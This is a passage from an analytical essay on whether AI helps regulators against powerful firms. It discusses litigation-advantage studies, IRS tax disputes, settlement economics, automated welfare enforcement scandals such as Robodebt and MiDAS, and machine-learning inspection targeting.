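Galanter called his essay speculative, but later researchers tested it. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) analysed a sample of published decisions by the US Courts of Appeals from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 70% of its cases, compared with 48.2% for businesses and 35.1% for individuals. Appeals courts usually uphold the decision below, so the study also calculated a "net advantage", which is how often a party wins its own appeals minus how often its opponents win theirs. The government's net advantage over businesses was 21.9 percentage points, and ranged from 9.3 to 32.3 points across the five periods studied.

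The federal government was clearly not in the position of the regulator that wins 9% of the time. However, these figures cannot show how it fares against the richest companies, because Songer and colleagues put businesses of every size into one category. Governments also choose their cases carefully. Galanter cites research finding that the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, authorised appeals there in only a tenth of the cases that the government lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The statistics also leave out lawsuits that a regulator lacks the money to bring against powerful firms, so a regulator could have an excellent record in court and still deter very little.

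Repeat players' advantage in court comes partly from their lawyers. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer and Songer used statistics and interviews with more than 60 appeals judges to show that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently contribute to their success. They also found that the US government has a larger advantage than other parties. If AI made good legal work available to everyone, the part of the advantage that comes from lawyers should shrink. That would help a poorly funded regulator against a rich firm, and might slightly reduce the advantage of a government department that already has excellent lawyers.

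### Tax cases that last a decade

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has long fought some of the world's largest companies. Many of these disputes concern transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge one another. A company can license a recipe or software to its own foreign subsidiary for a low fee, which moves profit out of the United States.

In 2015 the IRS told Coca-Cola that it had undercharged its units in countries including Ireland, Brazil and Chile. The IRS won in 2020, and Coca-Cola has paid $6 billion in tax and interest, which it hopes to recover, according to The Daily Upside's *Coca-Cola Shakes Up $20 Billion Tax Dispute*. The appeal was not argued until June 2026, with about $20 billion at stake. Three of the four largest accounting firms filed briefs supporting Coca-Cola, and the fourth, EY, is its auditor. The outcome could affect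 how the IRS taxes other multinationals (Randall, 2026, *Coca-Cola's $20B tax fight reaches federal appeals court this week*). The accounting firms advise many of those companies, so the precedent matters to them as well.

Microsoft may face a similarly long process. The IRS said in 2023 that the company owed nearly $29 billion in back taxes, penalties and interest on income from Puerto Rico, Ireland and Singapore. Microsoft said it would appeal.

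In its disputes with Meta, the IRS is drawing on an earlier win against another company, much as Galanter expected a repeat player to do. In 2019 it won a case against Altera, a chip company, over whether companies must share the cost of employee stock options with foreign affiliates. Moses (2026), in *Meta Must Share Option Costs Post-Altera, IRS Says*, reports that the IRS now relies on that ruling to add roughly $3 billion to Meta's income for 2017 and 2018.

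A court ruling does not always end a dispute. In 2025, the US Tax Court decided a case over the value of Facebook's intangible property. The IRS has since increased Meta's income for 2017 to 2019 under a different rule, which lets it revise such valuations in light of later profits. Meta complains that the IRS is valuing the same property again by another method, according to Moses (2026) in *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*. Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill* reports that the IRS, in turn, told the Tax Court that Meta was recycling arguments an appeals court had already rejected.

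Equal tools might do little to shorten such cases. The central question is often what unrelated companies would have paid for something that nobody sells on an open market. Two teams with excellent AI could each produce hundreds of plausible valuations, and a judge would still have to choose. But a slow case can still be a strong one, and because companies owe interest on unpaid tax, they gain less from delay than a lender that can keep charging an unlawful fee until it loses. These disputes are also unusually large, and a typical audit is much less likely to last ten years.

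### Cheaper work and more of it

So far, the contest model has taken each side's effort as given, but litigants decide how much to spend. Suppose the agency and Merrow are fighting over a $400,000 fine, value it equally and can spend as much as they like. In this model, each does best by spending a quarter of the amount at stake, or $100,000. If a unit of legal work costs $100, each buys 1,000 units. If AI cuts the price to $10, each still spends $100,000 but buys 10,000 units, and each still has a 50% chance of winning.

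Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that the value of legal work in American courts often depends on how it compares with the other side's, so when both sides become more productive, "competitive equilibria simply shift upward." AI makes motions and briefs cheaper without necessarily making it easier for clients to get the outcome they want.

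The essay's main evidence comes from discovery, when each side has to give the other relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also created far more of them. A party could drive up its opponent's search costs by demanding too many documents, or hide the important ones by handing over too many. The full essay, also published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports that large companies spent an average of $66 million each on major cases in 2000 and $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial.

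This evidence is suggestive but limited. The companies reported their own costs, and the defence lawyers' clients would benefit from tighter limits on discovery. Spending could also have risen for other reasons, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what digitisation caused.

AI might even weaken the old tactic of flooding a regulator with documents. If Merrow answers a subpoena with a million irrelevant emails, a regulator with human readers may give up, but one with a capable model can search them in a night. Merrow would then need a tactic that still burdens the agency more than it burdens Merrow. It could dispute what the subpoena covers, because a judge has to resolve that.

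### The time of judges and officials

Judges may become the scarcest resource. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, which they call very rough but conservative, that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives that many. If the number of new cases triples, the backlog grows by 2,000 a year, and a case filed at the end of the first year would wait two years. At 500 false fees a month, Merrow would take about $1.1 million from borrowers during that wait, even if other litigants caused the backlog.

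American state courts have already faced a similar surge. Debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, partly because technology made them cheap to file. Some courts handed cases to assistants or applied lax standards of evidence.

Courts have better options than that. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges appoint neutral experts, paid by both parties, instead of relying on two opposing teams of specialists. A judge can also appoint a "special master", an independent person who manages complicated parts of a case such as document disputes. Both measures should help the side with the smaller budget because they reduce the benefit of extra effort. Page limits have the same effect, as does the 30-unit limit in the last row of the table. Judges could also use AI themselves, and an early report suggests that it is helping Brazilian courts work faster. But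 Curl and colleagues want human judges to keep making the decisions, which limits how much AI can speed up the process.

Regulators have begun to face the same pressure before cases reach court. In *The "Inequality of Arms" Problem*, an article for the law firm Kingsley Napley, Etherington (2026) writes that a number of regulators report a marked increase in long, sophisticated submissions produced with language models. Complainants and regulated professionals can reply to a regulator's letter within minutes, but the regulator still has to consider the evidence fairly, give reasons, and check for misquoted laws and invented cases.

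Etherington gives no figures, and describes complainants and individual professionals more than large companies. Still, a firm with better AI and a larger budget could do this more effectively. Etherington advises regulators to control the process early. They do not have to answer every point, and can set page limits, issue templates and ask people to clarify confusing submissions. They should also give less weight to polished writing and more to records made at the time. These remedies need no new powers, but Merrow could challenge a limit that stopped it from presenting a real defence.

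The increase in submissions can also help regulators. Etherington notes that AI helps people with poor literacy explain their complaints. A borrower who would once have ignored a $90 charge might now send the agency a clear account and the bank statement, giving it a lead it would otherwise have missed.

### Who has to prove it, and who settles

In an ordinary enforcement case, the agency has to prove that the firm broke the rule. This burden could matter more when both sides have good AI. Suppose that in 100 cases the evidence clearly favours the agency in 40, clearly favours the firm in 40, and is evenly balanced in 20. The agency loses the balanced cases, so it wins 40. If AI helps each side find a plausible answer to the other's strongest points, the number of balanced cases might rise to 40, with ten fewer clear cases for each side. The agency would then win only 30, even though AI had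 helped both sides equally.

If the firm had the burden of proof, the same change would raise the number of agency wins from 60 to 70. American tax law assigns the burden roughly this way, because a taxpayer who challenges an IRS assessment in the Tax Court usually has to show that it is wrong.

AI regulators are often in the harder position because, as Singh and colleagues note, they must prove non-compliance while the developer knows far more about its own system. Results from a limited sample of tests can also be disputed, since a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. The licensing scheme from Singh and colleagues, described earlier, would move the burden of proof to developers, but it relies on incentives alone and assumes that firms calculate rationally. A reckless developer could pay the entry fee and enter the market anyway.

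Most disputes never reach a judgment, so settlement terms affect deterrence more than verdicts do. Suppose the agency seeks a $1 million fine from Merrow and has a 60% chance of winning. A trial would cost the agency $200,000 and Merrow $50,000. The agency should accept any offer above $400,000, the expected fine of $600,000 minus its trial costs. Merrow should be willing to pay up to $650,000, the expected fine plus its own trial costs. If they settle at the midpoint, Merrow pays $525,000.

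| Effect of AI on costs | Agency's cost | Merrow's cost | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $50,000 | $525,000 |
| Cuts both by 80% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $585,000 |
| Lets Merrow double the agency's cost | $400,000 | $50,000 | $425,000 |

Cheaper litigation helps the agency here because it had more to lose from a trial. If Merrow can use AI to make the case more expensive for the agency, the advantage shifts to Merrow. The agency does not usually keep the fines it collects, so an expensive case hurts it by forcing it to drop other cases, but the effect on its bargaining position is similar.

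Settlement can also free officials for harder cases. The IRS office that handles appeals has trained about 75 more officers as mediators and reports good participation in its fast-track settlement programme, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026). Whether settlement strengthens enforcement depends on the terms, because a regulator that accepts reduced payments to clear its backlog leads firms to expect the same in future cases.

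### Powers that firms do not have

In the contest model, the regulator and Merrow are the same kind of player with different budgets. But a regulator has several powers that a firm lacks, and these can outweigh a large difference in effort.

The agency can compel Merrow to hand over records and make its managers testify, within the legal limits already described. Merrow can ask a court for some of the agency's documents once a case begins, but it cannot inspect the agency whenever it suspects a mistake. In the model, the agency's power to compel evidence works like the owner's written instruction, making each unit of the agency's effort count for more.

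A regulator can also get a firm's money frozen or its conduct halted before the final decision, usually by asking a court. India's securities regulator, for example, has barred a trading firm from its markets by an interim order. Such orders change who benefits from delay. Without one, Merrow earns $45,000 from the false fee each month the case continues. If a judge stops the fee and freezes $1 million of Merrow's money, each extra month costs Merrow money instead, and it loses its reason to flood the agency with motions. But a freeze can ruin an innocent lender, so courts demand evidence first.

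Licensing can deter more strongly than fines. At 500 false fees a month, Merrow gains $540,000 a year. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the deterrence condition requires a 54% chance of a penalty after one year. If Merrow would instead lose a licence worth $10 million, a 5.4% chance is enough. Licensing can also reverse the burden of proof, because the agency may be able to require Merrow to show that it meets the conditions before it can lend.

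Finally, the state can set reporting duties, such as the duty suggested earlier to keep a signed request for each optional service. If Merrow lacks a document that the law required it to have on the day of the loan, its AI's arguments cannot supply one. Merrow can forge the document, but then it risks a more serious penalty.

Firms do have some power of their own. Galanter observes that regulated companies can threaten an agency with political opposition, and a large company can lobby for a weaker law while it fights the existing one in court. Some can also move their business to another country.

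The strongest penalties are also the hardest to use against the largest firms. An agency can credibly threaten to close Merrow because its borrowers could go to another lender. Shutting down a developer whose AI runs in hospitals, banks and the agency's own offices would be much harder. If the developer knows this, the 3% fine may be the only penalty it takes seriously.

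## Automated enforcement against people with little power

The seventh premise of the reply is that the regulator aims its AI at powerful actors. Governments have used automated enforcement for more than a decade, and several of the best-documented programmes targeted people on benefits or low wages. A regulator that followed this pattern would examine the benefit claims of Merrow's borrowers rather than Merrow's fees.

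### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Employers' reports to the tax office usually gave a single figure for a much longer period. From a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019, the programme known as Robodebt compared these figures with the benefit records. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as actual income.

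The error is easy to reproduce by hand. In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $500 each time. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

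| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each benefit fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The system could automatically add a 10% penalty, which would bring the woman's bill to $6,435 when she owed nothing. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients do casual work. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, notes on Austaxpolicy that about 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods. A shift worker in youth care told a Senate committee that changing shifts made it impossible to report earnings accurately, according to barnoldlaw (2022).

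Officials had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Compliance officers used to examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers, according to Self-Employed Australia's extracts from the official inquiry. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the government's figure themselves, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier.

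The Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the Australian government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by the Prime Minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

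The scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but lasted another three years. It ended after Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. BTW Media reports that the government consented to orders in her favour and accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by APRA (2024), the country's prudential regulator. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

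### Nationality and repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials did not learn why an application had scored high. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model scored applications partly on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Two otherwise identical applications could therefore have different chances of review. In December 2021 the data authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

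The model was only part of the problem. Fraud teams also treated whole groups of parents as suspects, such as the customers of a particular childminding agency. The tax authority then interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

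Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and the government later recognised more than 30,000 victims. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group in 2017, but a parliamentary inquiry came only after further pressure from parents' lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. The inquiry's report in December 2020 led the government to resign the following month. This model was separate from SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a Dutch court had already ruled unlawful.

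### Fraud accusations in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided claims for unemployment benefits and accused claimants of fraud. When records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, alleged that the system spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did over a longer period. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, and found them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, on top of repayment, so a claimant wrongly accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000.

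Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them found 93% to be wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), that rate applied to decisions made by the computer, so it does not necessarily hold for all 53,633 cases. The state then reviewed about 28,000 more. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that by May 2017 the state had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) puts the number of people wrongly accused at 20,000 or more.

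The agency promised that, starting in autumn 2015, employees would double-check the system's findings. The following April, the state's auditor found that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it had accused them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants sued, and Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of every automated accusation. The reviews continued into 2017, about four years after the first accusations, and the state agreed to a $20 million class-action settlement only in 2022. WCMU (2024) reported that the state was still replacing MiDAS in 2024.

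### Tax audits of low-paid workers

The earned income tax credit adds to the income of low- and middle-income American workers. If the credit is larger than the tax they owe, the IRS pays them the difference. Claims contain many errors, partly because the rules on which children count are complicated, and official estimates suggest that about a quarter of the money is paid improperly. The IRS therefore has a reason to check them, and it audited 1.45% of claimants for 2014, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers, even though claimants earn less on average.

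Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They then used two statistical methods, one likely to understate the difference in audit rates and the other likely to overstate it. They tested both against voter records that included race. The results imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. Among those claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

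The selection software had no data on race, so the researchers examined what it was designed to find. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show what an audit would reveal about people the IRS would not normally select. They then simulated several ways to choose 1.45% of the credit's claimants for audit.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
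|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The IRS's main programme for selecting these audits looked for overclaimed credits, and the simulation with that goal produced audit rates close to the real ones. Overclaims often involve a child who does not qualify. These errors were more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules fit some families badly. For example, an unmarried person who supports a partner's child often cannot claim the credit for that child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who appeared poor enough to claim because they hid business income. These people were disproportionately not Black.

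The goal of finding overclaimed credits explained only part of the racial gap in audits, since a perfect search for them would have produced a smaller gap. Prediction errors may have widened the actual gap. The IRS checked claims against birth records, which more often lacked information about the father for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

These audits differ from the other three cases because no court or inquiry found the programme unlawful, and many of the people audited did owe money. But the IRS conducts 94% of its audits of claimants by post, and about two-thirds begin before it pays the refund, so a family can wait months for money it needs for rent even if its claim is correct. The IRS audits 1.45% of about 28 million claimants, or roughly 400,000 a year.

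The high audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The researchers first published their findings on race in 2023, after gaining access to confidential tax data. The IRS acknowledged the disparity that year and promised to make substantially fewer of these postal audits. In this case, independent access to the agency's data produced a correction that individual appeals had not.

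### What an audit model is told to look for

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines how the choice of model affects which income groups the IRS audits. It uses the same kind of random audits, but for taxpayers at every income level. In its simulation, the IRS audits the 0.644% of taxpayers each model ranks highest, or about 1.1 million people a year.

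Some models were classifiers, which predict the probability that a taxpayer owes at least $200 more than reported. The others predicted the amount owed. A model's target variable is the probability or amount it is trained to predict. The older method in the table approximates the one the IRS has historically used.

| Model | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found little or nothing | Cost of audits | Whom it selected |
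|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, simpler classifier | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | More people as income rises |
| Newer, more flexible classifier | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Low-to-middle and middle incomes, nobody in the top fifth |
| Model predicting the amount owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | Mostly high incomes |

Audits selected by the more accurate classifier found half as much money as those selected by the older one, and they shifted away from the richest taxpayers. Simple mistakes on the tax returns of people with modest incomes are easier to predict with confidence, so a model trained for accuracy will select those returns. A better model can therefore make enforcement less equal if officials give it the wrong target.

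Audit costs can also lead a tax agency to favor simple returns over complex ones. Suppose an audit of a simple return costs $25 and has a 90% chance of finding $500, while an audit of a complex return costs $1,000 and has a 30% chance of finding $20,000. A classifier ranks the simple return first because its audit is more likely to find money. A model that predicts amounts ranks the complex return first because its audit would find $6,000 on average, compared with $450 for the simple one. But an agency with a fixed budget may rank returns by the amount found per dollar spent, which puts the simple return first again, at $18 compared with $6.

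Black and colleagues found this pattern in the IRS data. Audits in the highest income group could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. With a budget of $125 million, roughly what the IRS was spending on these audits, choosing audits by return per dollar selected almost only people on lower incomes. With the model that predicts amounts, this method appeared to raise about $21 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because it combines the cost of ordinary audits, many of them cheap postal ones, with the amounts found by random audits that check nearly every line.

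The random audits used as training data also miss some of the more sophisticated evasion by people with high incomes, so even a model that predicts amounts may underestimate how much the richest taxpayers owe. Standard techniques for making a classifier fair did not help much. Two of them cut revenue from about $3 billion to below $0.7 billion and still selected too few people at the top. Requiring the IRS to audit each income group at least as often as the one below it reduced revenue by only about $50 million, though the audits still began mostly in the lower-middle part of the income range.

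### Why automation reached these people first

In all four cases, the state already held much of the data it needed. Employers report wages, and benefit applicants must describe their children, income and savings. An unemployed person's main income may appear in two government databases, while the evidence of a business owner's profits comes from records the owner keeps. Black and colleagues suggest that more reporting by third parties, such as offshore financial institutions, would make high-income tax evasion easier to predict.

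The rules also looked simple enough to turn into code. A program can subtract reported income from recorded income, or check whether two people have claimed the same child. It is much harder to write a formula for whether a multinational charged its Irish subsidiary a fair price for software. But the benefit rules in Robodebt were less simple than they looked, because they required income for each fortnight. The program lacked that information and used an average instead.

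Each case was cheap, particularly if the target did not reply. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax would therefore cost roughly $310 more per audit but would find about $4,200 more. The IRS would need more skilled auditors or would have to audit fewer people at first.

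People with small debts and little money rarely appeal. One study of postal audits of credit claimants, cited by Black and colleagues, found that the IRS judged up to 75% of those audited non-compliant because they had not replied, the letter could not be delivered, or they had sent too little evidence. An agency that treats a missing reply as proof of guilt will record many successes without knowing how many are real. In Michigan, officials upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. The few people who appeal may be unusually sure of their case, but such a result can still be a warning.

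Even successful appeals may not stop a programme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while Robodebt continued. These first-level decisions did not bind officials in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish them. The government was what Galanter calls a repeat player, so it could accept a loss over one person's debt and keep sending letters to other people.

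The reversed burden of proof strengthened the other advantages. If officials had needed payslips before they could claim a debt, each case would have cost more, and a person's failure to reply would not have established that they owed anything. Michigan's questionnaires and the Dutch demands for complete receipts had a similar effect. A powerful company would have replied with a lawyer's letter, and the agency would have had to find better evidence or drop the case.

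### What more capable AI would change

These cases do not prove that a regulator with AI will target people with little power. Three of the programmes belonged to schemes that mainly pay benefits, so most of their targets were bound to be claimants. Inquiries also tend to investigate failures, and a system that catches dishonest companies attracts less attention. The American tax evidence is more informative because the IRS oversees both rich and poor and could choose whom to target.

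The systems were also crude. A capable model could use payslips to identify that a woman had changed jobs and that averaging did not fit her case. It could also help with the complex returns that have needed expensive specialists. In the earlier example, if better AI raised the chance of finding unpaid tax in a complex return from 30% to 90%, a classifier would give simple and complex returns equal priority, and so would an agency that ranks audits by yield per dollar. If accuracy stayed the same, AI would have to cut the cost of the complex audit from $1,000 to about $333 to make the two equal in the agency's ranking.

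AI will probably make simple audits cheaper as well. Suppose the agency has $125,000 and 4,000 simple returns to check. Checking them costs $100,000, which leaves enough for 25 complex audits. If AI halves both costs, the simple returns take $50,000 and the remaining $75,000 pays for 150 complex audits, six times as many, even though the agency still puts the simple returns first. But if the government responds to the savings by halving the budget, the number of complex audits falls back to 25.

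American governments have often chosen to cut the IRS's budget. During the cuts between 2010 and 2016, the audit rate for people with incomes of $1–5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail, but 25–40% of those who audit in person. In the first half of 2025 it lost about a quarter of its workforce, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.

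AI would improve an agency's ability to analyse data more than its access to data. It can extract more from the records the agency already has, but it cannot read an offshore account that no bank has to report. Lawmakers decide who must report what. If they give an agency more data on benefit claimants but nothing new on companies, better AI will widen the gap in how closely the agency watches the two.

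AI could make appeals easier for people who cannot afford a lawyer. The woman in the Robodebt example could give an AI assistant her bank statements and ask it to write the objection. But the people most likely to miss a letter may still not appeal. An official can also waive one person's debt without changing the programme. Class actions and published tribunal decisions are better ways to stop a repeated error, and they depend more on the law than on AI.

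Better AI would not change who bears the burden of proof or who is targeted, because officials and legislators decide both. They may also ignore warnings. LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers, reports that the social services department raised the need for new legislation in early 2015, before Robodebt went to cabinet. The proposal given to ministers did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the Royal Commission called the proposal misleading. A more capable AI might have repeated the department's warning, but an obedient one would still have calculated the debts as instructed.

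Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations against claimants while doing too little about employers that were behind on their obligations. The Associated Press reported that a state audit faulted the agency for not fully complying with calls to take delinquent employers to court. Better detection, with or without AI, would not have fixed this because the agency already knew these employers were behind.

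A recent British case suggests that the same pressures persist. Carers lose all of their Carer's Allowance, a weekly benefit, if they earn more than a set limit. In November 2025 an independent review by Liz Sayce found that official guidance on averaging irregular earnings had been wrong for years, and the government expected to reduce or cancel the debts of about 26,000 carers. The benefits department had also received automatic alerts about possible overpayments but had checked only about half of them, so small debts grew without carers knowing. The state had the data and the software but lacked staff and correct rules.

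The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) proposes that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit such systems. It also proposes restoring a six-year limit on recovering old debts, so people would not have to find very old payslips. Services Australia says the government has accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. These reforms would make errors easier to detect and challenge, but they would not require any agency to spend more of its capacity on companies.

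## Machine detection aimed at firms

Regulators have also used machine learning to choose which firms to inspect, with some good results. These results are the best practical evidence for the reply, although most of the careful studies predate 2025. In those studies, statistical models ranked firms by risk, and people still carried out the inspections.

### Two field tests

The clearest success is in hazardous waste inspections. Since 2015, the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab has worked with the EPA on a model that uses nearly two decades of records to predict where inspectors would find severe violations. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* estimates from past inspections that the model would raise the share of visits in which inspectors find a severe violation by 46%. But those inspections covered only about 2% of sites, and officials had not chosen those sites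 at random, so the estimate might not have held for the rest.

EPA officials were unconvinced, so the lab proposed a contest. Over several years, the agency and the model each chose half of the sites to inspect, according to a seminar summary from Bay Area Science. Inspections chosen by the model found severe violations 79% more often than those chosen by the agency (the lab's web pages put it at 82%). If 20 in every 100 inspections chosen by the agency found a severe violation, about 36 in every 100 chosen by the model would have, at the same cost. The gain in these real inspections was larger than the estimate from past records.

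The result also eases the earlier doubt about better targeting. Inspectors already find some violation at most of the large waste producers they visit, but the model was used to find severe violations.

The lab says the EPA then decided to use the model nationwide, though the agency's system for ranking waste producers appears to have come into use only recently. The researchers have since built an air pollution model that they estimate could almost double detection. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes their proposal, from a winter 2026 funding round, to give inspectors access to the model in stages and study whether they use its predictions.

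A field test in India was less encouraging. Some Indian firms exist only on paper and issue false receipts, which real businesses use to claim back tax they never paid. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that flags such firms for tax officials to inspect. Flagging a firm helps little unless officials cancel its registration before it issues more receipts. The model predicted well on old data and in the field, but the inspections produced no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The researchers attribute this to selection bias and to the difficulty of fitting the model into the tax department's existing systems.

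### Estimates from past inspections

Other studies have estimated what a model would have achieved if officials had followed it. *Refining public policies with machine learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, used about 19 million tax returns from Italian sole proprietors, who run a business without a separate company. The tax authority audits only about 2% of these returns, and nobody knows what it would have found in the others. However, officials have five years to audit a return, and they audited some in the fourth or fifth year after passing over them in the first three. The results of these later audits gave the researchers part of the missing information.

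For each local tax office, they removed the 10% of early audits that the model rated least promising and simulated several replacements.

| What replaces the least promising 10% of audits | Change in evasion detected | Change in tax recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| The most promising later audits | +39% | +29% |
| The most promising of all returns, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

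The last row relies on the model's own predictions for returns that nobody audited, and Battaglini and colleagues call it speculative. The row above it uses real audit results, and its 39% gain is worth about €175 million a year in detected evasion.

The government would collect much less of that money promptly. In about half of the audits, the taxpayer appealed, did not respond or paid only part of the bill, and the study counted these cases as recovering nothing. The two columns also come from separate simulations, which selected audits for different targets. When the model selected audits by how much evasion they would detect, recovered tax rose by only 10%, or roughly €10 million a year.

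Linear regression, a much older technique, would have increased detection by 31%, and the more sophisticated model added eight percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from ranking the returns systematically, so a regulator with little money could get most of it with the older technique. But even the more sophisticated model explained only about 13% of the variation in detected evasion, so a more capable AI with the same tax returns might not find much more. The gain also fell to 18% when each replacement had to come from the same income group as the audit it replaced, a restriction that addresses Black and colleagues' concern about who gets audited.

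Workplace safety offers better evidence of what inspections achieve, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They also estimated, from simulations rather than direct measurement, that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they translate this estimate into up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no change in the inspection budget.

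OSHA has tended to inspect workplaces with high past injury rates. In the simulation, choosing workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries worked best, and choosing those likely to have the most injuries at the time of inspection worked nearly as well. Both methods depend on accurate injury records. A blog post from the Center for Progressive Reform warns that selecting workplaces by injury rate misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately.

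The largest estimate concerns water pollution. The Clean Water Act covers more than 300,000 American facilities, and regulators can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a given year, according to Stanford News (2018). Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, trained models on past inspections and estimated through simulation that inspecting the riskiest facilities could uncover more than seven times as many violations. But a facility that knew the model rated it as low-risk could pollute without expecting an inspection. In a simulation that gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and accounted for each state's budget, the number of violations found only doubled. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites this lower figure.

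### Deployed and announced systems

The fastest reported enforcement comes from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Chakraborty and Bhatia reported in Business Standard in September 2026 that SEBI had acted against a JPMorgan Chase unit that August, six days after SEBI's surveillance systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction. SEBI banned the unit from trading, then lifted the ban after impounding the alleged illegal gains. It had expanded its team of engineers and analysts from about 20 to more than 200 in five years.

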